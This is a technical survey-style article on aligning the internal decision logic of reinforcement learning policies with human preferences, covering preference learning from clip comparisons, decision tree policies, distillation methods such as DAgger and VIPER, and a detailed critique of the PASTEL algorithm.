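# Aligning the internal decision logic of reinforcement learning policies with human preferences

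## What it means to align a policy's decision logic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people supply the goal by comparing examples of the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to produce more of what they prefer. These comparisons carry little information about the rules behind the behaviour. A smaller body of research applies human feedback to those rules, or to the decisions that follow from them, using decision trees, named concepts, marked features, reasoning steps and readable reward functions.

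*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a state as a set of features, each with a value. For a car, these features might be its speed and the colour of the traffic light ahead. At each time step the agent takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for the immediate outcome. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of these rewards. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Its decision logic consists of the tests, features and intermediate steps that lead from the state to the action. Most current policies are neural networks, and nobody can read their decision logic from the weights.

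Feedback can change what a policy does, which decisions it makes in given states, and how it computes them. Policies can match in one of these respects and differ in another. For example, two driving policies can behave alike on every road they have driven but decide differently on a new one. Even two policies that make the same decision in every possible state can use different tests to reach it.

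### Learning from comparisons of behaviour

A reward function for scrambling an egg is hard to write down, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that uses such judgements to train a policy. People watch two video clips, each one to two seconds long. Each clip shows a trajectory segment, a short sequence of the policy's states and actions in its environment. People mark one clip as better, mark the two as equal, or decline to compare them. Supervised learning fits a neural network, the reward model, to their answers, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the reward that this model predicts. These steps run concurrently, so people keep judging new behaviour.

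The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the answers to the reward. It makes the odds of preferring one item to another depend on the difference of their utilities. Here the utility of a segment $\sigma$ is the predicted reward $\hat r$ summed over its states and actions:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t)$$

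If $R_1$ exceeds $R_2$ by 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip 73% of the time, and if by 3, 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy between these predictions and the answers:

$$-\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

A preference for the first clip sets $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$, and a tie sets both to one half. The dataset excludes pairs that people could not compare. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

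Contractors who did not know the algorithm provided the labels for most of the benchmark tasks, and one of the researchers did so for two robot tasks. For comparison, a simulated judge always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, except in one case where they were more efficient, although each human result rests on a single run. For goals without a reward function, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

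This is outcome feedback, a human judgement of a behaviour or its result, made without reference to how the policy arrived at it. The raters see a clip and the reward model receives observations and actions, so neither uses information about the policy's internals.

### Two trees that the comparisons cannot separate

In an invented example, a car approaches junctions in city traffic, and its policy has two actions, brake and drive on. Tree A has one test, whether the traffic light is red. If it is, the car brakes; otherwise it drives on. Tree B instead tests whether the brake lights of the car ahead are lit, with the same two outcomes. All the footage comes from rush hour. There is always a car ahead, and its driver brakes whenever the traffic light is red and at no other time.

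| Traffic light | Brake lamps ahead | Tree A | Tree B | In the footage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Lit | Brake | Brake | Yes |
| Green | Dark | Drive on | Drive on | Yes |
| Red | Dark, or no car ahead | Brake | Drive on | No |
| Green | Lit | Drive on | Brake | No |

If both trees start in the same rush-hour state with the same traffic around them, they choose the same action and reach the same next state at every step until the clip ends. The two segments are therefore identical and have the same summed reward $R$, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives $e^R/(e^R + e^R) = 0.5$ whatever the reward model has learned. Allowing for random answers doesn't change this. A rater can only call the pair a tie, and a tie between identical segments adds $\log 2$ to the loss for every possible $\hat r$, so no number of such ties affects the fit. Adding a third clip doesn't help, because it would win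 or lose against both trees with the same probability. During policy training, both trees collect the same predicted reward on these roads, so the algorithm has no basis for switching from one to the other.

On an empty road at night, tree A stops at the red light but tree B drives through it. For the purpose of obeying traffic lights, the brake lamp is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. Researchers found a real shortcut in an agent trained to play Pong, which relied on the opponent's paddle. Tree A also makes a mistake, because it drives on at a green light when the car in front has stopped for a pedestrian. A sensible person who saw both trees would probably ask for one that tests both the traffic light and the brake lamp.

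One clip of a red light on an empty road would distinguish the trees, and ordinary comparisons would then be enough, but somebody has to know that the clip is missing. A person who can read tree B can see what is wrong with it without the clip. Christiano and colleagues take their clips from the policy's own trajectories and prefer pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, which doesn't help if the empty road never appears in those trajectories. They also found that a reward model trained only on early behaviour could miss part of the goal. With simulated labels on Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score.

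In a stricter case, two policies make the same decision in every possible state but compute it differently. No feedback on behaviour can distinguish them. The difference is harmless while the policies run unchanged, but it matters when someone wants to check or edit the logic.

### Hard trees and soft trees

A decision tree policy is a tree of yes/no tests on state features, with actions at the leaves. *MAVIPER* (2022) gives the usual definition, in which each internal node compares one feature with a cutoff value. The test results determine a path from the root to a leaf, which gives the action. Such a tree is called "hard" because a state goes wholly left or wholly right at each node.

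Hard trees fit badly with the way reinforcement learning usually works. Training a neural network means nudging every weight a little in the direction that raises the return, and a yes/no test has no slope to follow. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used soft, or differentiable, trees. Each node computes a probability of taking the "yes" branch:

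$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(w \cdot x - b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $w$ a weight for each, $b$ a threshold and $\alpha$ the steepness. If $w \cdot x$ is 0.5 above the threshold, the "yes" branch has a probability of 62% with a steepness of 1 and 99% with a steepness of 10. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, and the policy averages the outputs of all its leaves, weighted by these probabilities. Every part is now differentiable, so gradient methods can train the whole tree at once.

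Differentiable decision trees are harder to read than ordinary ones because every leaf contributes to every action and each node weighs a mixture of features. In *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, Yang (2026) measured this mixture on 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. An average node used the equivalent of 45 equally weighted pixels. A penalty on spread-out weights reduced this to 9 and slightly raised accuracy, but on a smaller dataset about wines the same penalty lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Yang's evidence for reinforcement learning comes from two training runs per environment, so it is only suggestive.

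To get a readable tree, Silva and colleagues hardened the soft tree after training. They kept only the feature with the largest weight at each node, turned the gradual split into a yes/no test, and kept only the most probable action at each leaf. On cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the average return fell only from 500 to 499.5. On lunar lander it fell from 97.9 to −88, so the readable tree was in effect a different and much worse policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) still uses the largest-weight rule. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes a less drastic conversion, "freezing", which makes the splits sharp but keeps the weighted sums. Freezing needs very steep nodes, which cause numerical problems for gradient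 methods, and the resulting tree is harder to read.

*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) removes the gap between the two trees by keeping the tree hard throughout training. Each node tests a single feature, and a differentiable substitute for the choice of feature lets gradients pass through the node. The leaves hold small linear formulas for quantities such as steering. These trees matched the alternatives or beat them, by up to 33% in driving scenarios, and had several hundred times fewer parameters than the neural networks.

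Silva and colleagues tested whether people can read such trees. They gave 15 participants a hardened cart-pole tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network, and asked them to work out by hand what each would do in five states. Participants were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated them as easier to use. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently reported that they would have given up. The study tested how people follow a policy, not how they correct one, and cart-pole is one of the simplest control problems.

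### Distilling a tree from a neural policy

The other common way to get a tree is distillation, training a simple model to imitate a more complex policy. The naive version fits a tree to recordings of an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this goes wrong. One mistake takes the learner into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples and makes further mistakes. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, the added loss over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that comes to 100, equivalent to an error at every step. If the learner instead has that error rate on the states it visits, and the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss, the total added loss grows as $T\epsilon$,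 or about 1 in this example.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works towards this second situation:

1. Run the expert and record each state together with the expert's action.
2. Train a policy on the records.
3. Run that policy, mistakes included, and have the expert supply the action it would have taken in each state along the way.
4. Add these corrections to the records, retrain on everything, and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best on validation.

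The expert can be a person or a program. In one experiment by Ross and colleagues, the expert was a human steering a car in a racing game, and in another it was a near-optimal planner playing Super Mario Bros. When a neural policy is turned into a tree, the network is the expert and no human judgement is involved.

DAgger counts all disagreements as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, show with a constructed environment how misleading that can be. One policy agrees with the expert in every state but one and earns nothing, because that state is where the expert turns off to collect the reward. Another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore uses the network's Q-values, its estimates of the return from each action in each state. VIPER runs DAgger's loop, but before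 each round of training it draws a new sample from the records and gives each state the weight

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the gap between the return expected from the network's own choice and that from the worst available action. Suppose the worst action costs 1 point on an open road and 100 at a red light. The red-light state then appears a hundred times as often in the sample. A standard tree-learning algorithm fits a tree to the sample, the new tree gathers the states for the next round, and at the end VIPER returns the best tree of all the rounds.

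VIPER produces much smaller trees than DAgger. For a perfect score on Atari Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as features instead of pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger 7,967. For cart-pole, VIPER needed only 3 nodes (one test and two leaves), the same size as trees A and B. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace the rules behind a single action in a tree as large as the Pong one, but could not do the computation unaided. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees do not offer the best available balance between size and performance. Both algorithms also need an expert they can keep querying. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) proposes a method that instead learns a simple policy from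 a fixed set of recordings.

Bastani and colleagues went further with a toy version of Pong, for which VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in testing. Using a theorem prover, they found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. They located the region where the tree chose badly and added one node at the top with a safer action, then used the prover to verify that the repaired tree never loses. Here the researchers acted as the experts and corrected the decision logic in the full sense.

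### When the tree is the policy and when it only describes one

The toy Pong tree learned to imitate the original neural network, but the network did not fail in the position where the tree did. Anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have blamed the network for a mistake it does not make.

Saulières's survey makes roughly this distinction, separating policies that are understandable by their form from surrogate models, which are readable imitations of an opaque policy. Among the works in the survey, 10 learn a decision tree directly as the policy and 17 learn one as a surrogate. Paleja and colleagues object to using surrogates in safety-critical settings because an after-the-fact ("post-hoc") explanation may fail to capture how the model really decides, or may hold only for some states.

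The effect of feedback on a distilled tree depends on whether the tree or the network controls the car. If the tree is in control, it is the policy, even though it was distilled from a network, and adding a new test at its root changes how the car drives on the next journey. If the network is in control and the tree only explains it, the same edit has no effect on driving until further training transfers it to the network, and each time it is uncertain whether the network will then follow the new rule. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation, or a displayed reasoning step, reflects the computation that produced the action. A tree that is itself the policy is faithful by construction, but its features still need to mean what their names suggest.

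### Where feedback can enter

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists ten types of feedback, including comparisons of trajectories, preferences between actions, corrections, advice and natural language. Nearly all of them concern behaviour or single actions. The survey has no separate type for structural feedback, which is a human judgement or correction of the decision logic itself, although a remark in natural language could express it. The driving example shows the main places where a person could intervene.

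| Place | What a person might do | What this changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | Read trees A and B and choose A | How the policy computes its decisions |
| Single rule | Replace the brake-lamp test with a traffic-light test | How it computes them |
| Concept | Bar the policy from using brake lamps at all | The information it can compute with |
| Relevant feature | Mark the traffic light in a clip as the thing that mattered | What training emphasises |
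| Individual decision | Approve of braking in this state, whatever happened next | The decision in that state |
| Reasoning step | Reject "the car ahead is moving, so the way is clear" | The displayed reasoning, and the computation only if the display is faithful |
| Reward | Add a penalty for crossing a red light | The goal of training, and through it behaviour |

People can bar a policy from using a concept only if the policy has a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named quantities that all information must pass through before the policy chooses an action. The formal counterpart of feedback on individual decisions is regret, the expected return lost by making those decisions instead of optimal ones.

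Who gives the feedback also matters. Experiments with a simulated judge can show that an algorithm uses correct answers well, and researchers can show that an edit works by editing their own trees. Neither shows that a driver with no training in the field would notice the brake-lamp test or know what to replace it with.

The reward is the easiest of these places to misread. A person might approve of every line of a readable reward function, including its penalty for crossing a red light. Trees A and B would still earn the same reward in rush-hour traffic, because neither ever crosses a red light there.

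## Choosing between whole decision trees: the PASTEL algorithm

People who can read decision trees can compare two and pick the better one, as raters do with clips. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on such comparisons, called PASTEL (Preference Aligned Selection of Trees via Evolutionary Learning). During training, a user compares complete tree policies. PASTEL uses these choices to estimate which attributes the user values in a tree, and evolves new trees to match.

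The main reason to ask about whole trees is that some properties belong only to the tree as a whole. For example, a user who wants a tree with at most 15 tests can't express that as separate limits on its branches. Allowing seven tests on each side of the root would rule out a tree with three on one side and eleven on the other, although it has 15 in total, counting the root. Allowing eleven on each side would permit a tree with 23. Fairness is often a property of the whole tree too. The gap between a loan policy's approval rates for two groups depends on all the paths that applicants take through the tree, so no one can calculate it from a single leaf. Ordinary reward models can't represent such properties because they add up scores for single states and actions.

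Researchers had used people's choices between whole models to guide a search before PASTEL. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) recruited 61 engineering students to guide a program that evolved formulas to predict house prices and credit approval. The students repeatedly picked the more interpretable of two formulas, and the search used their choices as it ran. Virgolin and colleagues hoped to extend this approach to decision trees and to reinforcement learning. Milani and colleagues' claim to be the first to train interpretable reinforcement learning policies with preference feedback is compatible with this earlier work.

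### The training loop

PASTEL works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary neural policy and distil a varied population of trees from it. Milani and colleagues run VIPER with several different depth limits and keep every tree it produces, not just the best.
2. Set up a small ensemble of estimates of what the user wants. The experiments used three.
3. Discard every tree that another tree matches or beats in all respects.
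4. Choose a pair of the remaining trees and ask the user which is better.
5. Adjust each estimate to fit the answer.
6. For each estimate, run an evolutionary search for trees that score well under it. Pool the results and return to step 3.

When the questions run out, the estimates vote on the final tree, and a random draw settles any tie.

There are infinitely many possible trees, so the algorithm can't keep a separate score for each. It describes every tree by a short list of attributes instead. Each experiment used four:

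| Attribute | CartPole | PotholeWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 to 500 | −170 to 49.95 |
| Depth | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Number of leaves | 1 to 1,024 | 1 to 1,024 |
| A yes/no attribute | Whether the tree tests a particular state feature | Whether it takes a particular action |

PotholeWorld is a simple driving task in which the agent chooses one of three lanes at each step and has to avoid potholes.

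The utility of a tree is a weighted sum of its attributes, $v = f^\top \theta$, where $f$ is the attribute list and $\theta$ holds one weight per attribute. If a lender scored loan policies on approval rate and fairness, weights of 0.3 and 0.8 would mean that it cared more about fairness. A Bradley–Terry model with one extra parameter turns utilities into choices:

$$P(\text{first} \succ \text{second}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(v_1 - v_2)}}$$

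The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably the user picks the tree with the higher utility. Because each attribute has a single weight, users can read the estimate and object if it looks wrong, which they can't do with the neural reward models that researchers fit to clips.

### One question, worked through

In this invented example, PASTEL shows a user two cart-pole trees. The large tree earns the full reward of 500, has a depth of 8 and 30 leaves, and tests the cart's velocity at one of its nodes. The small tree earns a reward of 450, has a depth of 3 and 5 leaves, and doesn't test the velocity. Dividing reward by 500, depth by 10 and the number of leaves by 50 puts all three on a scale from 0 to 1.

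| Attribute | Large tree | Small tree | Current weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Depth | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| Leaves | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.25 |
| Tests the velocity | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The large tree has a utility of $0.5 - 0.2 - 0.15 = 0.15$, and the small one has a utility of $0.45 - 0.075 - 0.025 = 0.35$. If $\beta = 10$, a user with these weights would have a 0.88 probability of picking the small tree.

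Now suppose the user picks the large tree. PASTEL updates the weights by logistic regression, one answer at a time:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left(o - \sigma(\theta^\top d)\right)d$$

Here $d$ is the large tree's attributes minus the small tree's, or (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 1), and $o$ is 1 because the user picked the large tree. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.1 in this example. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the utility difference of −0.2 into a predicted probability of 0.45. This is 0.55 below $o$, so the weights move by $0.055 \times d$, to about (0.5055, −0.2225, −0.2225, 0.055).

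The update rule leaves out $\beta$, so the predicted probability here is 0.45 rather than 0.12. This does little harm, because the estimated weights can grow to make up for the missing $\beta$, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the trees.

The velocity weight moved most because the trees differ most in that attribute. The user may have chosen the large tree only because it tests the velocity, but the new weights also penalise depth and the number of leaves slightly less. One answer isn't enough to tell which difference mattered. The small tree still leads, by 0.117 instead of 0.2, and the user would have to give the same answer three times to reverse the order.

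### Which trees the user sees

PASTEL shows people only trees on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other tree dominates, because repeatedly asking whether they prefer an obviously better tree wastes their time. One tree dominates another if it is at least as good in every attribute and better in at least one. A third tree with attributes (0.85, 0.4, 0.2, 0) would drop out of the worked example because the small tree gets more reward with fewer levels and leaves. The large and small trees both stay, since choosing between them means weighing reward and the velocity test against size.

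To apply this filter, the algorithm has to know beforehand which direction is better for each attribute. Assuming a direction is safe for reward, but it could go wrong for a yes/no attribute such as whether the tree tests the velocity. If the designers assume that testing the velocity is good, the filter discards a tree without the test in favor of an otherwise identical tree that has it. A user who doesn't want the tree to test the velocity may then never see the one they would have chosen.

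To pick a pair of trees from the frontier, PASTEL calculates how each estimate would change if the user preferred one tree or the other. It measures the cosine similarity between the two resulting lists of weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It then asks the user about the pair with the lowest average similarity across the ensemble. In the example, a vote for the small tree would move the weights to about (0.4955, −0.2725, −0.2725, −0.045). The cosine similarity between these weights and those after a vote for the large tree is 0.981, an angle of 11 degrees.

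A low similarity is only partly a sign that the user's answer is uncertain, though Milani and colleagues treat it as one. If $p$ is the predicted probability that the user picks the first tree, a vote for it adds $\alpha(1-p)d$ to the weights and a vote against it subtracts $\alpha p d$. The two results therefore differ by exactly $\alpha d$, whatever $p$ is. If two pairs of trees differ by the same amount, the rule picks the pair with the closer utilities, whose answer is harder to predict. But the rule also favors larger differences, so it can pick a pair of very different trees even when the current weights already predict the answer fairly well.

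### Breeding new trees

PASTEL can create new trees, whereas a film recommendation system can only rank existing films. It does this through evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats the process over many generations. *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees* (Custode, 2020) had already applied this method to trees. PASTEL runs one search for each estimate in the ensemble and scores every tree by its utility under that estimate.

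To find a parent, the algorithm draws a few trees at random and takes the one with the highest score. It sometimes crosses two parents by subtree swapping, which picks a node and exchanges everything below it between the two trees. It then alters randomly chosen nodes in one of three ways:

- A random mutation gives the node a new test, with a random feature and cutoff, or a new action.
- Subtree rebuilding collects the recorded states that reach the node and learns the branch below it again by imitation.
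- Subtree removal replaces the whole branch with a single action.

Measuring reward is the slowest part, because each new tree has to control the agent for a while. PASTEL saves time by choosing adaptively which trees to try out. Its selection rule is modified from one used for bandit problems, in which a learner divides a limited number of trials among options with uncertain rewards.

Milani and colleagues chose evolution because hard trees don't suit gradient methods. That reason alone isn't decisive, since Paleja and colleagues kept their driving trees hard during gradient training, and Marton trains trees with single-feature tests by policy gradient in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. But these methods follow the gradient of the return, which doesn't include the number of leaves. Evolution needs only a score for each finished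 tree, so it can use any attribute a program can compute.

### Results with simulated users

The experiments used simulated users instead of people. Each user had four fixed weights, all multiples of 0.25, whose absolute values added up to 1. Milani and colleagues created 35 users for each environment and ran each one with three random seeds. The users answered 20 questions on CartPole and 40 on PotholeWorld, with $\beta = 10$.

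Milani and colleagues measured success by the final tree's utility under the user's true weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They set the top of the scale by running their evolutionary search with the true weights, and the bottom by running it with the signs of those weights reversed. A score of 1 therefore means that PASTEL did as well as its search would have done with the user's weights known from the start, though better trees might exist that the search never finds.

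PASTEL scored higher than two baselines in both environments. One was VIPER, which ignores preferences and returns the tree with the highest reward. The other, Randomized Dueling Preference Selection (RDPS), has the user compare the current favourite with a randomly chosen tree and keeps whichever the user prefers. RDPS learns no weights, so it can't use an answer about two trees to evaluate the rest. On PotholeWorld, RDPS started well but barely improved with more questions. For 20 questions, PASTEL took about five minutes and RDPS about one.

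The lead over VIPER depends heavily on who the simulated users are. There are 35 ways to divide a total weight of 1 among four attributes in steps of a quarter, and 15 of them give reward no weight. If smaller trees count as better, as the paper's emphasis on concise policies suggests, some of these users would most prefer a single leaf that always pushes the cart the same way. VIPER is bound to do badly with them. Few people choosing a controller would have such preferences, so the average is weak evidence of how much PASTEL would improve on VIPER in practice.

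The ablations, which remove one part of the algorithm at a time, are more informative. The table gives the average alignment score with its standard error.

| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 ± 0.004 | 0.987 ± 0.003 |
| No new trees, only the initial population | 0.935 ± 0.004 | 0.887 ± 0.020 |
| No interleaving: all questions first, then evolution | 0.716 ± 0.047 | 0.986 ± 0.003 |
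| No Pareto filter | 0.967 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.008 |
| Random pairs instead of the cosine rule | 0.971 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.003 |

On CartPole, most of the gain comes from the new trees. The order of questions and evolution makes no difference there. Milani and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the initial trees are good enough to learn the user's weights from.

More surprisingly, in PotholeWorld the version that asks all its questions first and then evolves new trees scored 0.716, far below the 0.935 of the version with no evolution. Both versions asked the user about the same initial trees. The utility estimates they learned were evidently good enough for choosing among those trees but not for guiding a search for new ones. Milani and colleagues explain that the initial population covered the better regions of the search space poorly. A search that maximises an estimate will also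 drift towards trees whose utility it overestimates, and without further questions nothing corrects the error. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a reward model only on early behaviour. In both cases, the remedy was to keep asking about the trees or behaviour that the current estimate had produced.

The cosine rule made no measurable difference. Random pairs scored 0.006 lower on PotholeWorld and 0.001 higher on CartPole, both within the margin of error. This may be because the Pareto filter has already removed the comparisons with an obvious answer.

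### The noise test

Milani and colleagues also report that PASTEL copes better than RDPS with inconsistent answers. They tested this on the cart-pole task at three values of $\beta$, which they labelled easy, medium and hard. Their own equation implies the opposite order. For two trees whose utilities differ by 0.2, as in the worked example, it gives:

| $\beta$ | Label in the paper | Chance that the user picks the better tree |
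|---|---|---|
| 10 | Easy | 88% |
| 30 | Medium | 99.8% |
| 50 | Hard | 99.995% |

Under this equation, the "hard" users almost never make a mistake. The paper's description of $\beta$ agrees with the equation. It calls $\beta$ an inverse temperature and says that the higher values create more disparity between the best and worst trees, which also means clearer choices. The labels would make sense if $\beta$ divided the utility difference instead of multiplying it, and the experiment's code may work that way.

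PASTEL still led at all three settings, but the published results don't show that its lead survives increasing noise. The best evidence on noise comes from the setting labelled easy, which the main experiments also used. Even there, the simulated users made only random, independent mistakes. Someone who consistently misreads deep branches, or always favours the tree on the left, would push the weights in the same wrong direction with every answer.

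### What four attributes leave out

The simulated users judged trees by the same four numerical attributes that the algorithm used to model their preferences. Milani and colleagues explicitly assume that these attributes are known and cover everything that matters to the user. They also list the fixed, linear preferences and the synthetic data as limitations. They chose not to recruit people, to avoid burdening participants without a clear research benefit.

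The assumption about attributes matters most for decision logic. The two driving trees from the previous section, one testing the traffic light and the other the brake lamps of the car ahead, both have a depth of 1, two leaves and the same reward in rush-hour traffic. If those are the only attributes, PASTEL cannot distinguish the trees. The difference $d$ is zero, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and no answer can change the weights. A person who looked at both trees could see which was better, but PASTEL could learn from their answer only if someone had already included "tests the traffic light" as an attribute.

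When the trees also differ in other attributes, the algorithm learns the wrong preference from such an answer. Suppose the traffic-light tree is also larger. If the user picks it for its traffic-light test, PASTEL infers that the user doesn't mind large trees.

Depth and leaf count also give little information about how a tree uses its tests. A full cart-pole tree of depth 3 has seven tests, each on one of four features, and eight leaves, each with one of two actions. That allows about 4.2 million combinations of the same depth and leaf count, even before choosing cutoffs. Most would control the pole badly, and reward helps rule them out, but it only reflects how a tree handles situations that occur in the trial runs.

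Even the attribute closest to the decision logic, whether the tree tests a given feature, is easy to satisfy without changing any decisions, and an evolutionary search is good at finding ways to do so. In the worked example, the new velocity weight is 0.055. The search could add a velocity test to the small tree with the same action on both branches. The extra leaf lowers the score by less than 0.005, so the score rises by about 0.05 overall, although the tree makes the same decision in every state.

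The linear utility also implies that a user will trade any attribute for any other at a constant rate. The starting weights in the worked example are one of the 35 possible divisions if smaller trees count as better. On the example's scale, a user with these weights is almost indifferent between a perfect controller with 10 levels and 50 leaves and a single leaf that earns nothing. A real user would more likely insist that the pole stays up and only then care about size. A yes/no attribute such as "earns at least 475 points" can express that preference, but again somebody has to think of it beforehand. Virgolin and colleagues avoided the linear assumption by fitting a small neural network to each student's choices, but the network's only inputs were six measures of a formula's size and complexity.

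Milani and colleagues propose asking users, "Which of these two options do you prefer?", but it is also unclear what users would look at when answering. Few people could take in a tree with hundreds of leaves, so the interface would probably have to show its attributes in a table. Users would then be judging a description of the decision logic rather than the logic itself. Evidence from related models is mixed. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025), 53 people ended up with 44 different versions of an interpretable prediction model, but personalising the model did not significantly improve the insights they drew from it.

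In PASTEL, the tree a user chooses is the policy, so the choice changes the tests the agent uses to compute its decisions. It also changes what the agent decides in particular states, and nobody reviews those changes. For example, a user who accepts the small cart-pole tree gives up 50 points without learning in which situations the pole now falls.

### Better trees to choose from

PASTEL can only offer users trees that are in its initial population or that its search finds. The ablations suggest that the set of available trees matters more than the choice of questions. Newer tree-building methods could improve this set, although they were not designed for use with human preferences.

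*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores et al., 2025) looks for the tree of a given depth with the highest return. It starts from some policy and calculates the value of each state, the return the agent can expect from there. Holding these values fixed, it searches for the tree whose actions give the highest total of immediate reward and next-state value across all states. It then recalculates the values using the new tree and repeats the search. Each search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. For example, a variable might be 1 if a certain node tests a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm solves the program by dividing the possible trees into groups, calculating an upper limit on the score within each group, and discarding any group that can't beat the best tree found so far. It divides them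 only on the variables that describe the tree, so it can handle the states separately and in parallel.

The main competitor, from *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, puts the tree and the behaviour in all states into one large optimization program. With trees of depth 3 and an hour for each problem, SPOT found a better tree on five of nine problems and a worse one on four. When SPOT started from the competitor's five-minute solution, it was better on five, equal on one and worse on three. At depth 4, SPOT was better on seven of nine without starting from that solution. Some of the reported gains exceed 1,000% only because the competitor's score was close to zero. The speed advantage is easier to interpret. On one problem with 4,093 states, a commercial solver took 11,528 seconds for a single round, while SPOT took 16 seconds on ten processor cores.

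One of the resulting trees controls a tiger chasing an antelope on a grid of 25 squares. Its eight leaves cover all 625 states. For example, when the antelope is near the left wall and the tiger is far away, the tiger closes the horizontal gap first. A user could read a tree of about this size in full before answering a question about it.

SPOT could supply PASTEL with a strong tree at each depth, so that users would not have to choose between trees that perform worse than they could for their size. Its 0/1 variables would also make some structural requests easy to express, since banning a feature or capping the number of tests takes one additional linear constraint. But SPOT requires a finite list of states and the exact probability of every transition between them. Xiong and colleagues' largest problem had 7,958 states, and cart-pole's continuous positions and speeds would first have to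 be divided into discrete steps. Each round of SPOT also finds the best tree only for the previous policy's values, and the proof that the rounds converge to the optimum assumes that a tree of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy.

However, an optimiser that returns one tree per depth doesn't let users choose between two equally good trees of the same depth that rely on different tests. *BASIL* (Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) may be more useful for this purpose. It evolves short lists of rules with a quality-diversity search, which looks for a variety of good solutions rather than a single best one.

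Pruning produces a series of trees from large to small. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) distils a neural policy into a tree with up to 1,024 leaves and then cuts it back. The algorithm runs the tree, counts how often the agent passes through each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the tree again and accepts the cut only if the reward has not dropped too far in that step or fallen below an overall minimum. If the cut fails, it halves the batch and tries each half separately, which isolates the nodes that the reward depends on. It also merges any two leaves under the same test that have the same action. This merging would remove the dummy velocity test from the small cart-pole tree, so doing it before computing the attributes would close that loophole in PASTEL.

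Their results for a lunar lander with continuous controls show what users might have to choose between. Of the 15 intermediate trees that Ringer and Tokic list, only five would pass PASTEL's Pareto filter if reward and leaf count were the only attributes:

| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 769 | 230.6 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

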